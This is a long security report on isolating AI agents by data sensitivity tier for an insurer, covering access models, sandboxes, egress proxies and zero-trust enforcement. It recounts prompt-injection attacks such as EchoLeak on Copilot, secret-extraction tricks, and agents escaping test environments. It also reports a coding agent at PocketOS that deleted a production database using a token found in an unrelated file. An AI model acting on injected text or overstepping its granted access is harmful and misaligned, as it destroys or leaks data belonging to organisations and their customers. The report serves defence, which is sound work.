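Bell and LaPadula exempted "trusted subjects", programs that people could rely on not to leak secrets, from the ban on writing to a lower tier. A language model can't qualify, because nobody can prove how it will respond to every input. But without any exemption, the customer service agent could never answer a customer, since an outside inbox counts as public. The insurer can solve this by treating each customer's registered address as a confidential destination for that customer's own record. Someone with the authority to declassify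 the data must approve any other release to a lower tier.

### Keeping untrusted text away from trusted actions

Bell and LaPadula's rules allow writing upwards. An agent that reads the open web could add text to a medical file, because this discloses nothing, but it could also corrupt a diagnosis. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, dealt with this in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He ranked data and programs by how far people could trust them and turned the two rules around. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself, and it may not write to data more trustworthy than itself:

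$$\text{trust}(\text{source}) \ge \text{trust}(\text{agent}) \ge \text{trust}(\text{destination})$$

Prompt injection breaks this rule, because text from a stranger steers an action that only a trusted person should control. But strictly applying the rule would stop an agent that pays claims from reading claimants' letters. Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read anything but its trust level falls to that of the least trustworthy item it has read. After reading a letter, the agent could still draft a summary but no longer issue a payment.

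Secrecy and trust need separate labels. If they shared one scale, the two inequalities would together require the source and destination to have the same level, and data could never move between tiers.

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning gave a general method for combining labels. She arranged them in a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a lowest label above both (their join) and a highest label below both (their meet). For a tier $t$ and a set of compartments $K$, these are

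$$\text{join} = \big(\max(t_1,t_2),\ K_1 \cup K_2\big), \qquad \text{meet} = \big(\min(t_1,t_2),\ K_1 \cap K_2\big).$$

The minimum rule takes the meet of the user, agent and task labels. Combined data gets the join of its sources' labels. If an agent reads an internal claims procedure and a confidential billing record, its answer is confidential and needs both the claims and billing compartments. A model's output may depend on anything in its context, so the join must include everything the agent has read, even if the answer seems to use only one document. A data owner may still have to raise the resulting label, as with the caseworker rota that revealed cancer claims.

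Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent, a modern system of this kind. It attaches fixed labels to every agent, tool and database, tracks how information moves between them, and allows an action, blocks it or asks the user. SEAgent stopped every attack in their tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. An earlier design, IsolateGPT, which gives each tool its own isolated model, lost up to 34% in task success. These results are encouraging for containing compromised agents. But they assumed that the tools were trustworthy and that an agent exceeds its task only when an attacker prompts it, so their tests don't measure how well SEAgent restrains an agent that misbehaves on its own.

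### Private data, untrusted input and a way out

A simpler test, which needs no lattice, is whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, all at once. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) because an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft.

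The combination is easy to create by accident. An email tool alone gives the agent access to private messages and lets any stranger send text to the agent. A link that the agent offers the user can carry stolen data out, as the invisible image did in the attack on ChatGPT. Willison points out that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route the data takes out, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources.

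EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, used all three. Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's email, documents and chats. Aim Security, which discovered the flaw, reports in *EchoLeak* that one email could make Copilot leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched, without the employee clicking on the email. The official vulnerability record, in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

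Each employee's Copilot could reach only the data that employee was cleared to see, but heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* notes that this data could still be sensitive. An outside attacker exploited the employee's access. Aim's researchers call this an "LLM scope violation", which United Nations University's *The silent threat lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes as untrusted input manipulating the model into fetching and leaking privileged data.

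A lower agent ceiling would have reduced what Copilot could leak but would not have closed the route. Organisations could close it by setting Copilot to ignore external emails, an option Aim Security mentions. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, and Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected.

### Choosing an agent's inputs and outputs

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

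- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have human approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant. Its designers could let it read only mail from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or make it wait for a person to approve each new message. Designers could also change which restriction applies during a session. For example, an agent could research a topic on the web and then permanently lose outside communication before it opens internal systems.

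Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes changes as well as leaks. Property B depends on what counts as sensitive. Meta expects that hijacking an agent with only A and C would have no meaningful impact, but this is true only if "sensitive systems" include everything in which a false or missing entry would do harm. For the insurer, that would include the public price list.

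Sensitivity tiers make the rule more precise, because controls on egress can tighten as the data becomes more sensitive. The insurer could use these settings:

| Highest tier the agent reads | Egress if all its input is trusted | Egress if any of its input is untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Any destination | Any destination, but a person approves changes to published information |
| Internal | Staff and named partners | Staff only, unless a person approves the message |
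| Confidential | Staff and outsiders entitled to the record | One fixed recipient entitled to the record, or drafts that a person sends |
| Restricted | Staff with the right compartments | One such employee's screen, as plain text without images or links |

The insurer's current assistant reads restricted files and customers' messages and can email anyone, so no row permits it. The insurer can replace it with three agents. A staff agent with an internal ceiling uses the handbook and the reviewed helpdesk solutions to answer questions. A customer service agent with a confidential ceiling opens only the record of the customer who wrote in. Software sends the reply to that customer's registered address, so instructions injected into an email can't redirect it, and the agent has no other customer's record to include. A medical agent reads restricted files, including reports from outside clinics,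 and shows its summaries to one claims handler.

Human approval is the weakest control in the table. Meta warns that users may confirm a message blindly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that when a person approves the final message, the agent has already read the sensitive records, and the approval doesn't prevent it from disclosing them by another permitted route. The agent should therefore have access only to the data it needs, even when a person checks everything it sends.

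### Four questions for approving an agent

The table covers data and egress but leaves out who answers for the agent and whether anyone would notice if it went wrong. Clinton includes both in the questions that Anthropic asks before approving an agent:

1. What untrusted content does the agent take in?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. What is its blast radius, judged by how much it can reach and how severe the harm would be?
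4. Can the organisation observe what it does and tell its actions from those of its users?

Clinton's main example is an agent that helps engineers respond when Anthropic's systems fail. It could read production logs without personal information, post in Slack, and draft a report afterwards. He answered "none" to the question about untrusted content, because the logs and the chat were internal. The agent could create documents and messages but not edit or delete anything. The worst outcome his team could think of was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted Slack channel. Every action also went to the company's security monitoring system.

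Other organisations should be careful about answering "none" for logs. A log often records text that outsiders send, such as the web address in a failed request, so an attacker can plant an instruction there. Such logs meet Clinton's definition of untrusted content, which includes anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter.

In November 2025, Anthropic moved this agent to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any engineer arrived, then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person still reviewed the change before it went live, and Clinton judged that the worst possible result was a proposed code change containing a line from the production logs. He concludes that organisations should limit an agent's access and actions without relying on what they believe the current model can't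 do. The review of the first agent had also missed the second agent's abilities. When an agent can message other agents, a reviewer has to ask the four questions about what they can do together.

### Damage without disclosure

Clinton seems too optimistic in considering the risk specific to agents close to zero when an agent takes in no untrusted content. On 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Neither PocketOS nor its hosting provider reported any attacker.

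In the first-hand account *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single deletion command to Railway, the hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the volume's backups too. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

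When Crane wrote his account, the newest backup he could restore was three months old. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) attributes this news to both Crane and Railway.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious. Each company has reasons to blame the other, but they agree that the token allowed far more than its purpose required and that the command took effect immediately.

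Crane also quotes a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence about why the agent broke them, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterward whether or not it matches the actual cause. The rules were only text in the agent's instructions. Crane argues that the token and the provider's software should do the enforcement, and the incident supports him.

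Nobody has reported that any data leaked. Sensitivity tiers could have helped indirectly, because an agent limited to the internal tier and below could not have read a credential in the restricted tier. But tiers could not have stopped an agent that already had permission to delete. Losing the booking lists would have disrupted the rental firms just as much if the lists had contained nothing secret.

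### A second rating for changes

The insurer should therefore give each store a change rating as well as a sensitivity tier. The change rating is the higher of the store's NIST scores for integrity and availability. A rule like the one for reading can then apply to edits and deletions:

$$\text{change rating}(d) \le \min\big(\text{authority}(u),\ \text{change ceiling}(a),\ \text{change limit}(k)\big)$$

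Here authority is the highest change rating that the user may alter, and the agent and the task have limits on the same scale. For the insurer, the two ratings might look like this:

| Store | Sensitivity tier | Change rating | What an agent may do without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published price list | Public | Moderate | Read and propose edits |
| Staff handbook | Internal | Low | Read and edit, with old versions kept |
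| Payment schedule without names | Internal | High | Read |
| Customer records | Confidential | Moderate | Read one record and propose edits |
| Medical files | Restricted | High | Read |

The payment schedule contains little that a competitor or a criminal could use, but deleting it could delay payments to thousands of people. The limit on what an agent may read therefore shouldn't determine what it may change. Biba's rule adds that after an agent has read untrusted text, it should change only stores with a low rating unless a person approves.

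A useful measure for these decisions is OpenAI's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount are within the agent's limits, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for. A spending cap alone would allow this, so the task limit has to specify kinds of action as well as amounts.

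Making an action reversible also reduces its effect. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through its API could be recovered for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from its dashboard already could. The insurer could give a store a lower availability score if the store had the same protection and staff checked that protection every day. The insurer can't recall a payment or a leaked medical file this way.

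Clinton recommends removing the delete action from an agent's tools if its owner fears losing a database. That works for an agent with a fixed set of tools, but one that can run arbitrary commands may find another way to delete the database, as the agent at PocketOS did when it wrote its own request to Railway. Clinton acknowledges this risk for programming agents, which could use an engineer's browser or command line to delete a production resource.

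### Whether agents should handle sensitive data at all

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Their reasons include excessive access and confused deputies. Agents may also act in unforeseen ways or behave differently during an evaluation, so testing before deployment may miss a danger. The agencies add that security tools and standards for agents are still immature, and that rules written for people don't always work for software. They advise organisations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks.

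Clinton argues that a security team should make risk "legible and bounded" because it can't reduce risk to zero. If the team refuses every request, he expects employees to connect agents without permission, leaving nobody able to monitor the agents or switch them off. He would approve an agent for a small group, watch what it does and then expand access. OpenAI also favours autonomy within enforced limits. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents, and Clinton's article promotes the controls in Anthropic's products.

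His concern about unauthorised use is reasonable, but he gives no figures for how often a refusal leads to it. His best-documented example also does little to refute the agencies. The incident agent read logs without personal information and could delete nothing, which is close to the low-risk work they would allow. He also cites a figure that supports caution. Research by the Ponemon Institute found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. The agent at PocketOS needed nine seconds, and he calls a response measured in days too slow for agents.

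The agencies' rule is also difficult to apply. Read literally, it would leave the insurer with only its staff agent, since almost every customer question involves a confidential record. A rule based on the tier alone would treat an agent that shows one record to its owner like an agent that can email a million records to anyone, even though the second could do far more harm.

The insurer should start from the agencies' position and make exceptions one agent at a time. The staff agent can go first, with its internal ceiling. The customer service agent can follow, with an employee sending each reply until the insurer has measured how often the drafts are wrong. The insurer should also check whether staff are pasting claims into outside chatbots, because that would make the delay riskier than it appears. The medical agent should wait until the insurer has built its sandbox and tried and failed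 to get a test file out of it.

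## Building an isolated environment for each tier

The insurer needs a sandbox for each of its three agents: the staff agent (internal), the customer service agent (confidential) and the medical agent (restricted). The simplest protection is to leave out tools that the job doesn't need. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, draws on six months in which the company's AI Red Team attacked agents to find their weaknesses. It ranks the ability to run arbitrary code as the highest-impact risk. A command line gives an agent that ability directly, and a file-writing tool can do so indirectly, because an attacker may be able to put commands into a settings file that another program later runs. The customer service agent only has to open a record and draft a reply, so the insurer should give it two tools, one for each job, and no command line. The medical agent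 does need to run code, because clinics send reports in many formats and it writes short scripts to extract the results.

### Process restrictions, containers and virtual machines

A program reaches files and the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The lightest kind of sandbox restricts these calls for one program and everything that program starts. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that does this with two Linux features. Landlock limits which files and network ports a program may use, and seccomp blocks whole kinds of system call. In one example, a program reads a private file and passes the text to a second program, which cannot open the file. An attacker who took over the second program would get only what the first had sent.

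These operating-system restrictions still apply to programs that the agent's own software can't supervise. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the same red team published in January 2026, points out that an agent's software can check a command before running it but can't monitor whatever the command then starts. However, the restrictions depend on the kernel, and a kernel flaw could let a program escape them. Wang and Zheng leave such flaws out of their threat model. Sandlock passed their ten tests, which checked that it blocked forbidden requests and allowed permitted ones but didn't check whether it could withstand an attempt to break out.

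A container keeps a program away from the host's files and hides other containers from it, but the program still uses the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, tested five products and found that the kernel version visible inside the container product was the same as the host's. Any kernel flaw that an ordinary program on the host can trigger is therefore also a threat from inside the container.

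gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles the container's system calls and makes its own, more limited requests to the host. During a data analysis task in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the container made 62 different kinds of system call on the host, gVisor made 41 and Firecracker made 13. An attacker has to find a flaw in gVisor first and then another in what gVisor can reach. NVIDIA prefers this to a plain container but warns that it may be weaker than full virtualisation.

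Firecracker creates microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel and are isolated from the host by processor features. A conventional virtual machine simulates many hardware devices, and each adds code that an attacker could exploit. AWS, which developed Firecracker, cut the devices to little more than a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard. According to the original paper, *Firecracker* (2020), each microVM has less than 5 MB of memory overhead. An attacker can still look for flaws in Firecracker or the processor, or misuse any channel that the host deliberately provides.

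The choice of product matters as well as the type of isolation. Andronchik and Lokhmakov listed 14 kernel features that past attacks have exploited and counted how many code in each sandbox could reach. The count was 5 for gVisor and 7 for E2B, which uses Firecracker microVMs, but 11 and 12 for two other microVM products and 11 for the container. Reaching a feature doesn't mean that an attack on it would work, and an attacker who takes over a microVM's kernel still has to get out of the microVM. Still, the differences show that the label "microVM" alone is not enough to compare products.

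Update speed varies even more. When flaws went through coordinated disclosure, the developers of the underlying software usually had a fix ready immediately, but some products took more than 471 days to adopt a new version. The default Firecracker version in self-hosted E2B had not changed for 399 days. The insurer should therefore ask a supplier how quickly it passes on security fixes, and check which version is running.

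### What isolation costs

*Nanvix* (2026) provides the best direct comparison, timing a small web service on one server. The "first reply" column includes the time to start the environment and set up its network.

| Environment | Median time to first reply | Median round trip once running |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary Linux process | 3 ms | 0.12 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker, started from scratch | 1,055 ms | 0.24 ms |
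| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | 69 ms | Not reported separately |

*Nanvix* presents a competing system, so its figures for rivals deserve some caution. Other measurements are much lower. AWS gives a start-up time below 125 ms for Firecracker, and *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) measured an average of 94 ms, or 30 ms with the network already set up. Much of the gap arises because the 94 ms measurement ended when software inside the microVM signalled that it was ready, while *Nanvix* waited for an answer to a web request. For process restrictions, Wang and Zheng measured about 5 ms of extra start-up time. A Docker container took roughly a quarter of a second to run a trivial command, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock.

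Most of these delays are small compared with the language model's response time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment of agents, reports that gVisor added 2–5 ms to the time needed to open a connection and 20–40% to the time needed to read files in sequence, while the model took 500–3,000 ms to respond. If the medical agent makes ten model calls of 1.5 seconds each, starting a microVM from scratch adds about 7% to the session time, and restoring one from a snapshot adds less than 0.5%.

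A programming agent may run dozens of commands a minute, and starting a new microVM for each would take more than thirty seconds for thirty commands. A sensible arrangement is one microVM per session, with process restrictions on each command inside it. The restrictions add about 0.15 seconds for thirty commands.

Poor compatibility can be a bigger drawback than slow performance. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of what programmers expect to do inside a microVM on a Mac. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself passed 19, and three other products passed 12. A sandbox that breaks ordinary tools gives staff a reason to run the agent outside it, so the insurer should try its real tasks before choosing one.

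### Separate accounts and networks

Suppose the staff agent and the medical agent run in two microVMs on the same computer, under one cloud account. An attacker who breaks out of the staff agent's microVM reaches a computer that also holds medical files. An administrator could also connect the two microVMs by mistake, by attaching the wrong disk or granting a permission to the whole account.

Separate cloud accounts make both failures less damaging, because permissions in one account don't apply in another unless someone grants them there. Separate networks stop the agents' computers from contacting each other directly. The insurer has to separate supporting systems too, including the servers that install software, collect logs and make backups. In the incident described earlier, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure of this sort. In 2026, agents at more than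 one AI laboratory reached real systems from test environments, so the insurer must verify its isolation rather than rely on the design.

Each extra account adds permissions, updates and bills to manage. The insurer could reasonably run the staff and customer service agents in separate networks under one account, and give the medical agent its own account and computers.

An agent that reads the open web also needs strong isolation, since any page could contain a prompt injection. If the agent can run code, it should run in gVisor or a microVM, on a computer that holds nothing from a higher tier.

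### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

NVIDIA's January guidance deals with programming agents, which often run on a developer's computer with all the developer's permissions. The red team considers three controls mandatory:

1. Block network access except to known, trusted destinations.
2. Block writing outside the agent's workspace, the folder where it does its task.
3. Block writing to the agent's configuration files, even inside the workspace. Only a person editing them directly may change them.

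The second and third controls are there because a file can remain after a session ends. If an injected instruction makes the agent edit a start-up file, the commands in it may run later, outside the sandbox and under the developer's account.

The red team recommends six more controls:

- Block reading outside the workspace.
- Put the whole programming environment in the sandbox, including extensions and start-up scripts, not just the command line.
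- Use virtualisation so that the sandbox has its own kernel.
- Ask a person every time an action would break an isolation rule, and never reuse an earlier approval.
- Supply only the credentials that the current task needs, preferably by a route the agent can't read.
- Delete or rebuild sandboxes regularly so that code, secrets and private data don't accumulate.

This ranking suits a developer's computer better than it suits data tiers. A sensitivity tier exists to limit what an agent reads, so the insurer should make the first and fifth recommendations mandatory for all its agents. It should also require a separate kernel wherever an agent with confidential or restricted data can run code. Asking a person for approval works when a developer is at the keyboard, but the insurer's agents run unattended, so the sandbox should refuse instead of asking.

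The guidance reports the red team's experience but gives no success rates with and without each control. NVIDIA also sells AI systems and publishes OpenShell, an agent sandbox that its July post suggests using. Most of the advice is ordinary security practice, though, and doesn't require buying anything from NVIDIA.

### Controlling egress with a proxy

A proxy is a server that makes network requests on another program's behalf. It controls egress only if the agent has no other way out. A setting inside the sandbox that tells programs to use the proxy isn't enough, because code can ignore it. A request should go through these steps:

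1. A firewall outside the sandbox blocks every connection except those to the proxy.
2. The proxy identifies which sandbox sent the request and finds the list of destinations for that agent.
3. The proxy compares the destination with the list and refuses anything missing from it. This is a default-deny rule.
4. The proxy looks up the destination's network address itself, so the sandbox never needs to send an address lookup.
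5. For an allowed destination, the proxy checks the kind of request and the exact page or function, then forwards the request and records its decision.

The fourth step blocks the route that the ping attack on Claude Code used. NVIDIA's January guidance recommends allowing DNS lookups only through trusted servers, but a trusted server that accepts any name would still forward the attacker's lookup. Sandlock avoids this by looking up the permitted names once, at the start, and using only the resulting addresses.

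The fifth step needs more work because encryption hides most of a web request from the proxy. To read the request, the proxy must decrypt it, and programs in the sandbox must accept the proxy's security certificate. Wang and Zheng make decryption optional in Sandlock. Without it, the proxy can limit which service the agent contacts but not what the agent does there.

The insurer's lists can get more restrictive as the tier rises. An agent limited to public data may visit any website, but the proxy must block the insurer's internal addresses so that a malicious page can't send the agent to them. The staff agent may contact the document search service and the model. The customer service agent may contact the model, the service that returns the current customer's record, and a mail service that fills in the recipient's address. The medical agent has no route to the internet and may contact only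 the medical file service, a model approved for restricted data, and a service that displays plain text to the claims handler.

Data can still leak through an allowed destination. As Wang and Zheng note, one network address can serve several sites, so a rule that allows a legitimate service by its address may also allow an attacker's. Even if the proxy allows a file-sharing site by its exact name, an injected instruction could supply the attacker's password and have the agent upload a file to the attacker's account. The same attack works on any service where an outsider can open an account, including some model providers. The proxy can prevent it by adding the insurer's credential and refusing requests that contain a different one.

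Clinton calls egress lists the strongest control against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can't send data to a destination the attacker controls. That holds only if attackers have no account at any listed destination and can't read the agent's replies. In the July work by NVIDIA's red team, egress controls forced the team to act through the agent, which made its attacks slower and less reliable. But the team could often get the agent to reveal credentials in the chat, which was a permitted destination.

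### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Developers often give a program its passwords and keys through environment variables, which are settings the program can read when it starts. This is reasonable when the program runs only the developers' own code, but an agent with a command line can print the variables with a single command. NVIDIA's red team also found tokens in command histories, settings files and code repositories. In one method, the team gave an agent ordinary-looking tasks that produced errors, then convinced it that a secret was the cause, so that it revealed the secret while fixing the problem.

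A safer design keeps the credential out of the sandbox. In the remote sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the agent runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's infrastructure. Its requests to connected services, such as a calendar, go to a proxy outside the sandbox, which adds the real token and forwards them. An attacker who took over the sandbox would not find the token there. Clinton also says that an internal agent wrote more than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic by July 2026, and that it runs in temporary virtual machines kept apart from the company's production keys.

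This protects the token, but a hijacked agent can still send a harmful request, and the proxy will add the token if its rules allow the request. The agent is then a confused deputy, as before. For the customer service agent, the proxy should therefore add the token only to requests for the current customer's record. It should identify that customer from the authenticated session, not from anything the model writes.

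The credential should also expire quickly and permit as little as possible. NVIDIA recommends issuing a token for a single task and revoking it when the task ends. The insurer's zero-trust systems handle giving each agent an identity and issuing those tokens.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Attackers may target tokens wherever they are stored after being moved out of the sandbox. Customers of the sales software company Salesloft connected its AI chat agent, Drift, to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. They did this with OAuth tokens, which let one application act in another without a password. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and that they stole the tokens.

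From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), published by Google's security researchers, describes the method. The attackers first counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases they could reach, then exported the records. Afterwards, they searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the database service Snowflake. Support cases were useful to the attackers because people paste credentials into them, which is also why the insurer's helpdesk tickets are dangerous.

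Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

None of these accounts mentions a prompt injection or a sandbox escape. The attackers could use the agent's permissions directly, so they did not need to deceive it. A sandbox around Drift's model would not have protected the tokens, which were stolen from Salesloft.

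Other limits could have reduced the damage. If the tokens had allowed Drift to add sales contacts but not to read support cases, the attackers would have found far fewer passwords. Restricting the tokens to Salesloft's own network addresses would have stopped the attackers from using them elsewhere. A short lifetime helps only if the thief can't renew the token, and The Hacker News reports that the attackers also took refresh tokens, which are used to obtain new ones. The insurer should therefore treat its credential proxy as a restricted system, limit how many records any one token can export, and practise revoking every token at once.

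### Memory, caches, logs and search indexes

A sandbox that the insurer deletes after each session protects little if the agent's notes go into a store that every other agent can read. Each tier therefore needs its own memory, caches, logs and search indexes, and each store needs its own access credential.

Separate stores are safer than a shared one with labels. In a shared search index, for example, the software must filter every search so that the staff agent receives only internal passages. If a programmer forgets the filter once, the agent can receive medical text. With separate indexes, the staff agent's credential can't open the medical index, so the same mistake reveals nothing above the agent's tier. The insurer will still need filters for compartments within a tier. It needs no searchable index of customer records, because the customer service agent can fetch the right record by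 its number.

A cache that stores answers only by the wording of the question can give one customer's data to another. If two customers ask "When is my next payment due?", the second may receive the first customer's date. The cache must therefore store the customer's identity and the answer's label along with the question, or hold only answers made entirely from public data.

Memory can leak data, and it can also let an instruction that an attacker plants in one session steer the agent in the next, as happened with ChatGPT's Mac application. The customer service agent should have a separate memory for each customer and delete it when the conversation ends, unless the insurer has a good reason to keep it.

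A snapshot copies everything in a microVM's memory, so the insurer should take it before any data or credentials enter the microVM. NVIDIA recommends avoiding storage shared between a sandbox and its host. If a task needs shared storage, the sandbox should never be able to write to a location from which another program runs code.

Logs are the copy of the data that the insurer is most likely to overlook, because it wants them to be detailed. Clinton says that Claude Cowork can send a record of every tool call to a company's security monitoring system, and that this record includes the text of prompts by default. The insurer should keep these full logs in the agent's tier. It can send the central monitoring system only the time, the agent's identity, the tool's name and whether the request succeeded, which is enough to raise an alarm.

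### The model provider as a recipient

An outside model provider receives everything in the agent's context, even when the agent runs in a sandbox. If the provider also hosts the sandbox, as Anthropic does for Cowork's remote sessions, it holds the files the agent creates there as well.

The insurer should therefore include each provider in the agent's egress list and approve it for a particular tier. Before sending confidential data, the insurer needs to know how long the provider keeps prompts, which employees can read them, whether the provider trains models on them and which other companies receive them. A contract can limit all of this, but the insurer has few ways to check that the provider complies.

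For restricted data, the insurer could run a model on its own computers or in a cloud account that it controls. This removes one recipient of the data but gives the insurer another server to protect. AWS designed Firecracker without support for the accelerator chips that large models usually need, so the model would normally run on a separate server that the agent's microVM contacts over the network. Because that server receives text from every session, the insurer should give the medical agent its own model server, or at least make sure that a shared server keeps no prompts, answers or caches from one tier where another tier can retrieve them.

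A model that the insurer can run itself may also be less capable than the best commercial one, and so may make more mistakes in medical summaries. The head of claims, who owns the medical files, should weigh those mistakes against the added disclosure from using a commercial model.

### Separating customers within one tier

Different customers' records may need to be isolated from each other even within the same tier. Asana, which makes project management software, released a connector for AI agents on 1 May 2025. The connector used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools. UpGuard (2025) reports that a bug could have let users of the connector see data from other companies' accounts. Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the connector offline and fixed it. It notified customers on 16 June.

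It is unclear how many companies were affected. Nudge Security, which sells security software, attributes an estimate of about 1,000 customers to Asana. UpGuard gives no total but says that Asana notified every customer with a user of the connector, so the estimate may count customers who used it rather than those whose data was exposed. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* says the tool leaked data for a month, but UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's information. The record supports about five weeks of possible exposure, with no known theft.

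If all the exposed data had been confidential and every user had been cleared for confidential data, a check on tiers alone would have allowed the access. The system failed to check whether each record belonged to the company making the request.

The insurer faces the same risk with a million customers. It can start a new sandbox for each conversation and give it access only to that customer's record, since building a million databases is impractical. The record service should take the customer's number from the login and ignore any number the model supplies. Separate encryption keys for large corporate clients would add another barrier. Before launch, staff can create two test customers, log in as the first and try to reach the second customer's record with every available tool.

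### Minimum controls for each tier

The following table combines the evidence above and applies it to the insurer. It is not a published standard. An agent with no command line and no tool for writing files can use a lighter sandbox than the first row requires.

| Control | Public | Internal | Confidential | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation for code | gVisor or a microVM | gVisor or a microVM | A microVM for each session | A microVM for each task |
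| Accounts and networks | Computers with no higher-tier data | Own network | Own network | Own account, network and computers |
| Egress | Websites through a proxy, with internal addresses blocked | Listed internal services and the model | Listed functions only, with a recipient that software chooses | No internet, only the file service, the model and a plain-text display |
| Credentials | None in the sandbox | Added at the proxy, read-only where possible | Added at the proxy, for one customer's record | Added at the proxy, for one task, then revoked |
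| Memory, caches and indexes | Own stores | Own stores, with filters for compartments | Separate for each customer, with no index of all records | Separate for each case, deleted when the task ends |
| Logs | Central monitoring | Full logs in the internal tier | Full logs in the confidential tier, event details only to central monitoring | Full logs in the restricted tier, event details only to central monitoring |
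| Model provider | Any approved provider | Provider under contract | Contract with limits on storage, staff access and training | Model that the insurer controls, or a provider that the data owner approves |

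## Enforcing the tiers with existing zero-trust systems

A sandbox and its proxy limit where an agent can send requests, but another system has to decide whether the agent may have the particular record it asks for. An organisation that has adopted zero trust already makes this decision for people, using an identity provider that signs staff in, an access proxy in front of its applications, and a policy decision point. To use these systems for agents, the insurer has to give each agent its own identity and include the data's tier in every access decision.

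### One request, from sign-in to log

Take the claims handler who asks the customer service agent to draft a progress report on a customer's claim. Her request goes through these steps:

1. The handler signs in with a password and a security key. The identity provider issues a signed token that shows who she is.
2. She opens the claim and clicks "draft progress report". The claims software creates a task record with the type of task, the customer's number, the tier limit and an expiry time ten minutes away.
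3. The insurer's platform starts a sandbox for the agent. An identity service checks which software is running there and issues a certificate for it.
4. The proxy outside the sandbox exchanges the handler's token and the agent's credential for a new token. This names both of them, works only at the claims service and lasts five minutes.
5. The model writes a call to the tool that fetches claim records. The sandbox's proxy adds the token and sends the call to the access proxy in front of the claims service, which is the policy enforcement point.
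6. The access proxy holds the call and sends its details to the policy decision point, which looks up the record's tier and compartments in the data catalogue.
7. The policy decision point allows the request. The access proxy forwards the call, and the claims service returns the record.
8. The access proxy logs the request, the decision and the reason.

The decision depends on these attributes:

| Attribute | Value for this request | Where it comes from |
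|---|---|---|
| User | Claims handler, clearance 3, claims and medical | Identity provider |
| Agent | Customer service agent, ceiling 2, claims and billing | Agent registry |
| Task | Progress report for one customer, limit 2, claims | Task record |
| Data | That customer's claim record, tier 2, claims | Data catalogue |
| Circumstances | Valid certificate, no records read so far | Identity service and access log |

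The model supplies only a tool name and a document number, so an injected instruction can't change the task or the customer.

A policy that applies the minimum rule and the compartments can be short enough for the head of claims to read:

```
permit read if
    the registry lists the agent, and its certificate is valid
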